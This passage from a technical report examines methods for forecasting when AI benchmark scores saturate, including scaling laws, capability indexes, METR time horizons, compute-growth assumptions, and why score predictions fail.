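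Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite. When they merged their two steps into one formula, the average error rose above 30 points. But they had to fit the formula's seven constants to the final results of just 16 models, and on one benchmark the fit failed completely. Krajewski and colleagues fitted two constants to many more runs. The earlier result is therefore good evidence against fitting many constants to few models, but only weak evidence against direct prediction in general.

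The distances also differ greatly:

| Forecast | Compute of the large model relative to the largest pilot | Reported error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, part of HumanEval (OpenAI) | at least 1,000 times | small, except on the easiest problems |
| Llama 3, ARC Challenge (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*) | 3,800 times | slightly too low |
| OLMo 2, eight benchmarks (Bhagia and colleagues) | about 80 and 200 times | 3.8 and 4.2 points on average |
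| Apple's models, 12 benchmarks (Krajewski and colleagues) | up to 6.7 times | 2.0 points on average |

The smallest average error comes from the shortest extrapolation, so the table doesn't show which method is better. For the two longest extrapolations, the companies reported results on only one benchmark or part of one, and they may have chosen cases that worked. For a model a few times larger than the biggest pilot, the direct formula is simpler and probably more accurate. Nobody has compared the two methods fairly over larger gaps, but two-step prediction has the advantage that it can use pilot models too weak to score above chance.

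Both methods assume that the developer trains the large model the same way as the pilots. When Krajewski and colleagues trained on ordinary web text instead, their models scored no better than chance on mathematics and programming, although eight other benchmarks still followed the formula. Their predictions also apply only to models before post-training, which changes the scores again.

### A worked saturation forecast

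Suppose two pilot models have corrected scores of 50% at 10²² FLOP and 70% at 10²³ FLOP. The developer wants to know how much compute would bring the score to 95%.

−ln Q is 0.693 for the first model and 0.357 for the second. Using ten times the compute divides −ln Q by 1.94, so 10^α = 1.94 and α is about 0.29. At 95%, −ln Q is 0.051, which is its value at 70% divided by 6.95. Reaching 95% therefore takes 6.95^(1/0.29) times the second model's compute, or about 830 times with unrounded values, which gives 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

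The second model could have scored 72% or 68% instead by chance, since the standard error of a 70% score on a 500-question test is about 2 points. The table shows the compute needed for various targets.

| Target (corrected score) | If the second model scores 72% | If it scores 70% | If it scores 68% | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.1 × 10²³ | 8.6 × 10²³ | 2.6 |
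| 90% | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 4.9 |
| 95% | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 8.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 9.0 |
| 99% | 4.7 × 10²⁷ | 2.4 × 10²⁸ | 1.7 × 10²⁹ | 36 |

A four-point spread in one pilot score changes the estimated compute needed to reach 95% by a factor of nine. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that shifts the forecast date by 16 months. But the same three cases give similar predictions for the next model. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the compute of the larger pilot, they predict scores of 86%, 83% and 81%.

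The difference arises mainly because the curve is nearly flat at the top. Around 50%, a tenfold increase in compute adds more than 20 points, so a one-point error in the score corresponds to an error of about 10% in compute. Around 95%, a tenfold increase adds only about 3 points, so the same one-point error corresponds to a factor of two in compute. An error in α also accumulates with each order of magnitude the forecast covers, and here the pilots are one order of magnitude apart, while the 95% mark is nearly three orders of magnitude beyond the larger pilot.

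More pilot runs would narrow the range, since a real fit uses more than two models. They would do less about the assumption that the score can reach 100%. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) drops that assumption by adding a constant to a similar formula for pass rates:

−ln Q = E₀ + A / C^α

The ceiling is then e^(−E₀), which is 100% only if E₀ is zero. Krajewski and colleagues also propose a version with a lower ceiling, for benchmarks with faulty questions.

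In the worked example, ceilings of 92% and 100% fit the two pilot scores equally well. With the 92% ceiling, the predicted score for the 10²⁴ FLOP run is 81%, only two points lower than with the 100% ceiling, but no amount of compute would reach 95%. The developer can't tell from middling pilot scores which ceiling is right, so they have to estimate it some other way, for instance by having experts check a sample of the answer key.

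Pilot runs are still useful for their usual purpose of predicting whether the next model will score nearer 70% or 85%. A forecast of how much compute will saturate the benchmark should be a range, and even a careful range may span an order of magnitude. Krajewski and colleagues report average errors but no calibrated ranges, and they list this omission among the gaps in their work.

### Reinforcement learning

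Pre-training forecasts leave out reinforcement learning, on which developers now spend much more than they did a few years ago. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied how to predict its results in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, most of them on mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. They fitted a curve with an explicit ceiling:

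R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed, and R₀ is its starting value. C is now the compute spent on reinforcement learning, measured in GPU-hours. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

In the longest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, then continued the run to 100,000. The later results followed the predicted curve closely. The fitted ceiling was 64.5%, and the run levelled off near 65%. In three repeats of a smaller run, the fitted ceiling varied by at most 1.5 points either way, and the team recommends allowing an error of 2 points.

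They also fitted a power law, A − D/C^B, to the same first half of the long run. It put the ceiling at 100% when they left out results before 1,500 GPU-hours, and at 74% when they left out those before 5,000. It was accurate only when they fitted it to results between 30,000 and 60,000 GPU-hours, where the run was already flattening. The two formulas are almost identical at high compute, so the difference comes from how they treat the earlier part of the run. The comparison somewhat favors the S-curve, because its fitting procedure allowed only ceilings between 45% and 80% and could not have returned 100%. Still, the S-curve's estimate was well inside those limits and didn't change with the starting point.

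This is a much more precise estimate of a ceiling than the pre-training formulas provide, but it required a larger share of the run's compute. The developer had to complete half the run to obtain the forecast, which covered only a doubling of compute. The test problems were also 1,000 held-out examples from the same collection as the training problems. In the main run, scores on a separate mathematics competition rose along with scores on the held-out problems. But some runs that updated the model on fewer problems at a time stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their held-out scores still rose.

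Shorter runs are more useful for choosing between training recipes. Khatri and colleagues compared recipes in runs of about 4,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours and found that some with better early results levelled off at lower performance. Extrapolating each recipe's performance curve let them reject those recipes before a long run. Extrapolation works only when training is stable, and their initial recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours.

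The ceiling in these curves applies only to one model trained with one recipe, and it can be far below the highest score possible on the benchmark. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing the model to write longer answers also raised it, although progress was slower at first. The 8-billion-parameter model leveled off near 65%, as forecast, but a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, scored higher on the same problems with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

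## How can outsiders forecast the date at which a benchmark saturates?

Outsiders can read published scores for thousands of finished models, though they can't run a company's pilot models. Plotting the published scores against training compute and extending the curve works badly, because companies get very different results from the same compute and many don't reveal how much they used. Some researchers instead predict a score from other scores, some predict the compute needed for a score, and some extend a trend in overall ability over time.

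### Predicting one score from others

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) measured this tendency using the scores of 77 models on common benchmarks such as MMLU and HumanEval. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in much the same way. They used principal component analysis to find a few weighted sums of the scores that reproduce most of the differences between models. One sum, roughly an average of all the scores, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Adding a second sum that emphasises mathematics and programming, and a third that mostly reflects programming, brought the total to about 97%.

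The factors link compute to scores in two steps:

P = θ log C + ν

logit(Y) = β₁P₁ + β₂P₂ + β₃P₃ + α

C is training compute, and P is a model's value on one of the three factors. The constants θ and ν differ between families, because some developers turn compute into ability more efficiently than others. Y is the score on the target benchmark, and logit(Y) = ln(Y / (1 − Y)), which turns an S-curve into a straight line. The constants in the second equation are the same for every family, so a forecaster can fit them to models from many companies at once, including models whose training compute is secret.

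Ruan and colleagues fitted the second equation to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and used it to predict the scores of 30 larger ones. They chose tasks on which scores had seemed to jump unpredictably, such as unscrambling words. The factors predicted the larger models' scores much more accurately than training compute did. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024. That September they checked them on 20 newer models, and the predictions held up well. This is better evidence than a good fit to old data, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to suit models that did not yet exist.

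The test on agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions, was much smaller. The formulas predicted GPT-4's results from those of weaker models, but the only held-out models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 on the other.

The method needs few models, since 12 well-chosen ones gave nearly the same results as all 47. It is most useful for a new benchmark on which few models have scores. It doesn't produce a date by itself. A future model has no scores to put into the formula, so the forecaster must first predict that model's factors.

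### The best score at a given amount of compute

Saturation depends on the best models, not the average one. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates a capability boundary, the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given amount of pre-training compute. The estimate uses about 7,000 models, nearly all with openly available parameters. Most had been through post-training, and many shared a base model.

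The boundary is an S-curve:

q(C) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + b log₁₀ C)))

Here y₀ is the score at very low compute, y₀ + L is the ceiling, and a and b set the position and steepness of the rise. Zhang and colleagues fitted the four constants by penalising the curve in proportion to its distance from each model's score, with 49 times as much weight on models above the curve as on models below it. As a result, about 98% of the models lie below the curve. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the fitted boundary is 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems.

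A forecaster can solve the same equation for compute. If the target is below the ceiling and p = (target − y₀) / L, then

log₁₀ C = (logit(p) − a) / b

Zhang and colleagues tested the boundary by fitting it to models from one period, usually three months, and checking it against models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), the coverage error was within 2 percentage points, meaning that between 96% and 100% of the newer models fell below the boundary.

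This result is weaker than it sounds. Since no more than 100% of models can be below the curve, the coverage error can never exceed 2 points on the high side, even if the curve is far too high. A flat line that did not vary with compute had an average error of 3.6 points across all six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. On a stricter measure that also penalises curves for being too high, the S-curve's loss was about a fifth lower than the flat line's. The test also covered only amounts of compute that the earlier models had used. It shows that the boundary was fairly stable from one quarter to the next, but a saturation forecast has to extend the curve to larger models and over longer periods.

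In mathematics, the score attainable at a given model size kept rising. Zhang and colleagues fitted a separate formula to model size and release date, and estimated the score that the best models with 13 billion parameters could attain. On the hardest level of MATH, this estimate rose from 3% for the earliest models in the data to 94% for the latest, from 2026. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15% to 52%. A forecaster who fitted a curve to the early mathematics results and never updated it would have expected saturation to take far more compute than it did.

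Better methods probably explain much of this rise, but perhaps not all. The comparison holds the number of parameters fixed, and developers now train models of a given size on much more text, which takes more compute. When Zhang and colleagues plotted recent mathematics scores against compute instead, the boundary had moved mainly among models trained with the most compute. Their compute figures also leave out reinforcement learning, so any gains from it look like a better score for the same compute.

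### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

A capability index sidesteps compute. Chess sites rate puzzles on the same scale as players, so that a player has an even chance of solving a puzzle with the same rating. Epoch AI uses this comparison to explain its own index, which rates AI models and benchmarks together. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who fitted this equation to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

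score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(A − D)))

A is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A steep slope means the tasks are of similar difficulty, so models go from failing most of them to solving most over a short range of ability. Because different benchmarks have some models in common, the fit puts all the models on one scale, even those that have never taken the same test. On this scale GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

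Ho and colleagues found that the ability of the leading models had risen by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They did not work out saturation dates, but their equation leads directly to one. Rearranging it gives logit(score) = α(A − D), so if ability rises by r units a year, the logit of the leading score rises by αr a year. The time until the leading model reaches a target is therefore

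t = (logit(target) − logit(current score)) / (αr)

Suppose GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 20% on a hypothetical benchmark with a slope of 4. The logits of 20% and 90% are −1.39 and 2.20, so with r = 0.55, reaching 90% takes 3.58 / (4 × 0.55), or 1.6 years, until around March 2027. The ends of the confidence interval for r give dates of December 2026 and August 2027. If the slope is 2, reaching 90% takes 3.3 years, until late 2028.

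In this example the slope matters far more than the rate of progress. The slope is hard to estimate on a new benchmark because most scores are still on the flat part of the S-curve. Ho and colleagues think that, for this reason, their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, which would make forecast dates too late. The basic equation assumes a ceiling of 100%, but a benchmark with faulty tasks needs a lower one.

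A single ability score also hides differences between developers. Claude models did better than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests understanding of images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues suggest that extrapolating a benchmark's own scores may work better when such specialisation affects it. The index is most useful when a benchmark is too new to have its own trend.

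Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Using data up to the start of September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the leading models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. That is about 0.59 units a year on the original scale, close to the earlier estimate. Models without reasoning gained only 6 points a year.

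The forecast date depends as much on the choice of trend line as on the data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and compared how well each predicted later ones, mainly over the next six months. On three of four measures, the best predictions came from one straight line for models without reasoning and a separate, steeper one for reasoning models. Several accelerating curves did almost as well but would give much earlier dates if extended for several years. The fourth measure, based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The other three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best. A rate of 14 points a year may therefore be too fast for a benchmark in another field.

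A forecast that extrapolates the past rate of progress may already be too slow for the most advanced models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises a report that the evaluation organisation METR published in November 2026 after investigating Anthropic for several months. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. This estimate includes models that Anthropic had not released, and the acceleration is much less clear in the public models alone. Outsiders can measure only the public models, so a company may saturate a benchmark internally some time before anyone else can tell.

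### METR's time horizon

METR is best known for another measure, the time horizon, which expresses ability in hours of human work. METR gives models a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to complete them. For each model it then fits an S-curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b is the steepness, and h is the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon usually solves tasks that take people minutes and usually fails at ones that take days.

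Between 2019 and 2025 the leading models' time horizon doubled about every seven months, and since 2024 it has doubled roughly every four months. If a benchmark's tasks each take people about 16 hours and the best model has a four-hour horizon, two more doublings would bring the score to around 50%. That would take eight months at the recent pace and 14 months at the older one. Saturation would take longer, because a model needs a horizon well beyond 16 hours to solve nearly all of the tasks.

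The doubling time is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that affects all tasks equally raises or lowers every horizon together, so it doesn't affect the doubling time. If METR recruited better people for the harder tasks, however, the doubling time could also be wrong, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

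The same proportional increase in task length can add very different amounts of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 of METR's tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who measured the doubling time while horizons were between two and 30 minutes would overestimate the speed of later progress.

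METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, has no upper limit in principle, but by 2026 it had in effect saturated. METR can estimate a model's horizon only if the model fails enough tasks, and the best models were failing very few. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

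*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, describes capabilities as getting harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress continued on tasks that a computer can check, but the models were weaker where success depended on judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

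Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend predicted. This doesn't refute METR's measurements, because the tasks and the ways of judging success differ, but it suggests that the trend would give too early a saturation date for a benchmark built from ordinary research work.

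### Turning compute into a date

Capability boundaries and pilot runs give an amount of compute, which a forecaster still has to convert to a date. Developers get closer to it every year in two ways, by using more compute and by finding algorithms that need less compute for the same result. Effective compute combines the two. It is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some reference date. If training compute grows by a factor g each year and algorithms add a factor a, the waiting time in years is

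t = ln(target / start) / ln(g × a)

In the previous section's worked example, a score of 95% required 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose a hypothetical developer's largest model so far used 10²³ FLOP (the largest companies passed 8 × 10²⁵ some time ago). The developer needs 800 times as much effective compute. If its compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms don't improve, that takes 4.2 years. It takes 2.5 years if better algorithms also triple effective compute each year, and 2.0 years if they multiply it by six.

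Estimates of the algorithmic gain vary widely. Ho and colleagues model ability as

A = k ln C + b

where C is training compute and b represents the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe, and got an average of 0.168. At that value, a fivefold increase in compute adds 0.27 units of ability. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and matching that with compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much. But the separate Llama families gave central estimates from 4 to 20, and the full range of uncertainty ran from 1 to 50. In the example, that range puts the waiting time anywhere between 1.2 and 4.2 years.

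In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used time horizons instead and estimated a factor of 3.5 a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 37. A factor of three to six is a reasonable central assumption, but it is too uncertain to support forecasts to the nearest month.

The gain from better algorithms also differs between benchmarks. The drift in Zhang and colleagues' mathematics results suggests that the gain there was large. It may have been smaller on their four stable benchmarks, but it would be easy to miss in a quarterly test, because even a sixfold yearly gain is only a factor of 1.6 over three months. Forecasts based on a capability index or a time horizon need no separate allowance for algorithms, because those trends already include past algorithmic improvements.

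### If compute growth slows

The simplest way to allow for slower growth in compute is to lower *g* and leave *a* unchanged. Whitfill and colleagues argue that this understates the delay, because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. If compute grows more slowly, algorithms improve more slowly too.

In their model, a time horizon depends on effective compute through a power law, and the rate at which algorithms improve settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. They also assume that companies keep dividing compute between training and experiments in the same proportions. It follows that

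growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

where c is a constant that they estimate from OpenAI's record since 2018. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so each doubling takes twice as long.

The same reasoning gives the waiting times below, in years, for the invented developer. Halving the growth rate means compute grows fivefold every two years instead of every year.

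| Yearly gain from algorithms before the slowdown | Compute grows fivefold a year | Compute growth halves, algorithms unaffected | Compute and algorithm growth both halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 3 times | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| 6 times | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

Whitfill and colleagues based their own forecast on OpenAI's 2025 projections of its compute spending, which imply slower growth from about 2028. Under those projections, AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, four years later than if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for harder targets because more of the progress towards them takes place after the slowdown. For the same reason, a slowdown that begins in 2028 would delay harder benchmarks more, and can't affect one that saturates in 2027.

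The evidence for the power law comes from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Within each family, the logarithm of the time horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute across about four orders of magnitude, with some flattening at the top. If the flattening is real, a slowdown would cause even longer delays. The model also assumes that the time horizon grew at a constant rate, but Epoch AI later found that two trend lines fitted the METR data better than one, which counts against this assumption.

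The assumption most open to dispute is that compute alone limits research on algorithms. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth reduced the growth of the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%. But they rule out AI systems speeding up the research without more chips. METR investigated Anthropic and attributed most of the recent acceleration there to AI doing AI research. If such gains continue when compute growth slows, the developer with sixfold algorithmic gains would wait closer to 2.6 years than 3.9, and possibly less than 2.6.

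## Why do predictions of benchmark scores fail?

The methods in the last two sections all extend a pattern from weaker models to stronger ones. The pattern can break if the scoring rule hid early progress, if the pilot models were badly tuned, or if a developer trains or tests the large model differently from the earlier ones.

### Abrupt gains

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper collects dozens of examples in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of compute and then rose. On a set of short arithmetic problems, scores rose at about 2 × 10²² FLOP for GPT-3 and 10²³ FLOP for Google's LaMDA. A forecaster who used one model family's threshold to predict the other's would have been off by a factor of five.

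In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers wrongly suspected that the model's design was at fault. Extrapolating GPT-3's scores would have predicted no improvement, but Google's PaLM later scored above chance with a similar design and about eight times the compute.

The scoring rule explains many such jumps, as it did for three-digit addition, and its effect grows with the number of steps. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each step right with the same probability, and it scores a point only if all ten are right. The score is then that probability to the tenth power. In this invented example, each tenfold increase in compute adds about ten percentage points to the chance of getting a step right:

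| Training compute | Chance of getting a step right | Average steps right out of ten | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 60% | 6.0 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 70% | 7.0 | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 8.0 | 10.7% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 9.0 | 34.9% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 9.9 | 90.4% |

The models improve steadily, but the score barely changes at first and then rises 55 points in the last row. On a test of 100 questions, the first two models would probably score zero. A forecaster who counted the first four models' correct steps could have predicted the fifth model's score of 35%, but the earlier scores alone would have provided very little basis for that prediction.

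Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most reported jumps in scores come from how researchers measure performance. They gave GPT-3 models multiplication and addition problems, and the jump disappeared when they counted how many characters of each answer were wrong instead of whether the whole answer was right. It also disappeared when they kept the original scoring but asked many more questions, because the small models got a few right.

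Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at the jumps that other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench. More than 92% appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. That figure would be weaker evidence if most of the tasks used those rules anyway, so a second test is more convincing. They took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped and rescored the same answers, and the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

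Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete. On six BIG-Bench tasks where scores jumped, they found that the loss on the right answers improved even while the scores were still flat. But they couldn't tell from the loss at what scale the scores would start to rise.

Some jumps also remain when the scoring rule changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. On eight, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese), models stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. On the two exams, the probability of the right answer, a continuous measure, started rising at the same point.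 The Brier score improved earlier, but it can improve merely because a model becomes less confident in its wrong answers.

The threshold of 2.2 is useful only for models trained on the same mixture of text, because other mixtures give different losses. It was also unknown until some models had crossed it. Du and colleagues trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and none of them clearly rose above chance on these four benchmarks, so a developer with only those models could not have predicted the rise.

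Chance can also make predictions fail. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models on addition, varying only the random numbers that set each model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes they fell into two groups, one that had learned to add the longer numbers and one that hadn't. As model size increased, the share of models that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Anyone who trained only one model per size could have seen either a jump or a smooth rise by chance. The two groups remained distinct when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy.

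They found the same split on MMLU. Retraining a language model from scratch many times would have cost too much, so they took a model with half a billion parameters and, 80 separate times, randomised its last layers and trained it further. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training text, some of the 80 models learned to answer in the required format and scored 25% or more, while the others scored close to zero. A model three times larger learned the format every time. This is an artificial version of training, so the proportions may differ in ordinary runs, but it suggests that a forecast for one expensive run should include a probability that the run fails to learn the skill at all.

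Some tasks can't be learned by a model with too few layers. In the addition experiments, models with a single layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide the layer. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that also requires a minimum number of layers, and presents it as a counterexample to the claim that jumps in ability are a mirage. It is a fair counterexample to the claim that all jumps are a mirage, but it is less relevant to a developer whose pilot models already have dozens of layers.

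*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under an all-or-nothing scoring rule but improves smoothly under a finer one. Whether the jump is called emergent hardly matters for forecasting. If a finer measure shows progress early, as it does for the arithmetic jumps, a forecaster can extrapolate that measure and convert the result back into a score. But if the finer measure is also flat, as the probability of the right answer was at first on Du and colleagues' two exams, the forecaster has nothing to extrapolate until a model starts to improve.

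### The wrong answers on a multiple-choice test

Smooth progress doesn't guarantee a predictable score, because whether a model chooses the right answer also depends on how it divides probability among the wrong ones. Suppose a model assigns a 40% probability to the right answer on a four-option question. It chooses correctly if it divides the other 60% equally, with 20% on each wrong answer, but incorrectly if it puts the whole 60% on one of them.

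In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how much this reduces predictability. For each question on ARC Challenge, they calculated the correlation between a model's training compute and its result, within each of five model families. When the result was the probability of the right answer among all possible texts, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they compared the right answer only with the other options, the share dropped to 40%. It fell further when they counted only whether the model chose correctly. The Brier score had smoothed out LaMDA's jumps, but it didn't make results easier to predict here, since it also depends on the wrong options.

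Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out over a whole test, because moving probability from one wrong answer to another changes the score only if one of them was close to overtaking the right answer. They suggest fitting a separate trend to each wrong answer to each question. That would be difficult, because the probability of the wrong answers varied by several orders of magnitude even when the probability of the right answer was the same.

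This explains why results on individual questions are erratic, but it is weaker evidence that scores on whole benchmarks are unpredictable. Krajewski and colleagues predicted multiple-choice scores to within a few points without modelling the wrong answers. Over a modest increase in compute, the combined effect of the wrong answers apparently changes slowly enough for a fitted curve to account for it.

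### How many tasks scale predictably?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examines 46 tasks from an earlier study to see whether scores follow a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss. They did on 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

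This count is strict, because a task that followed a clean S-curve could still be classed as a failure. Lourie, Hu and Cho excluded such curves because they are difficult to extrapolate, but they become much easier to extrapolate once the steep part begins. The count also treats each task separately, and averages over many tasks are usually smoother. Still, a developer who assumes that scores on a single task will follow a straight line will be wrong more often than right.

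They also found that a comparison between two training texts could reverse depending on which text was used to measure loss. One group of models was trained on C4, a collection of web pages, and another on a broader collection called RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models appeared to do better at a given loss when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models appeared to do better when it was measured on computer code. The CoQA scores were the same in both cases. Only the measured losses had changed, by more for some models than for others. Anyone comparing training texts this way should therefore check the result with a second measuring text, though a developer who keeps the training text and the measuring text fixed avoids the problem.

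Small differences in testing can also affect whether scores follow a trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared the same tasks in two studies whose models were trained on some of the same texts. On CommonsenseQA, scores followed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in the other, which offered fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, one study showed no trend because its models were too similar in loss, while the other covered a wider range of losses and did show one. Some tasks that seem unpredictable may therefore only need pilot models with a wider range of losses.

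### Better predictors and better pilot runs

If tasks scale in so many ways, using one formula for all of them is a mistake. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small neural network on the score histories of 144 training runs. The network predicts the rest of a new run's scores from those in the first 20% of training and from the probabilities that the model being trained assigns to individual tokens of a sample text. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-curves relating score to loss.

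Each method had an advantage in the comparison. Hu and colleagues gave the S-curves the true future loss, while the network had early scores from the run it was predicting. About 90% of the improvement remained when the network used only those scores. But a general-purpose curve predictor with the same early scores did only about as well as the S-curves, so learning from real training runs evidently helped.

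Hu and colleagues' network also predicts ranges meant to contain the true score 80% of the time, and they did so 77.6% of the time. It picked the better of two training runs in 77% of cases, compared with 64% for the S-curves. These results are useful for deciding whether to continue a run, but not whether to start one, because the network can't make a prediction until the developer has spent a fifth of the money. The tests also covered only multiple-choice tasks and models with up to 12 billion parameters.

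Predictions can fail because the pilots test too few combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for scaling laws in models of 4 to 34 million parameters, far smaller than most pilots. They found none when they tried only four combinations of settings per model size. With 64 combinations, they found a law, but it was imprecise. With 256, the law accurately predicted the loss of a model with 268 million parameters.

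Small models need careful tuning because good settings are rarer for them. Only 7.9% of combinations of settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If a developer tries the same few settings at every size, the smallest models will tend to end up furthest from the best loss they could reach. The fitted curve can then be too steep, and the forecast for the large model too optimistic. Tuning small models properly takes relatively little compute, since one run with a billion parameters uses as much as about 65,000 runs with 4 million.

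Even well-tuned pilot runs don't support long extrapolations. When Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted the law to separate samples of 128 runs per size, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther out, mostly because each sample gave a different estimate of the loss that no amount of compute removes. When they compared two model designs, one stayed ahead if both were assumed to have the same minimum loss, but the other eventually overtook it if the minimum could differ. They couldn't tell from the data which assumption was right.

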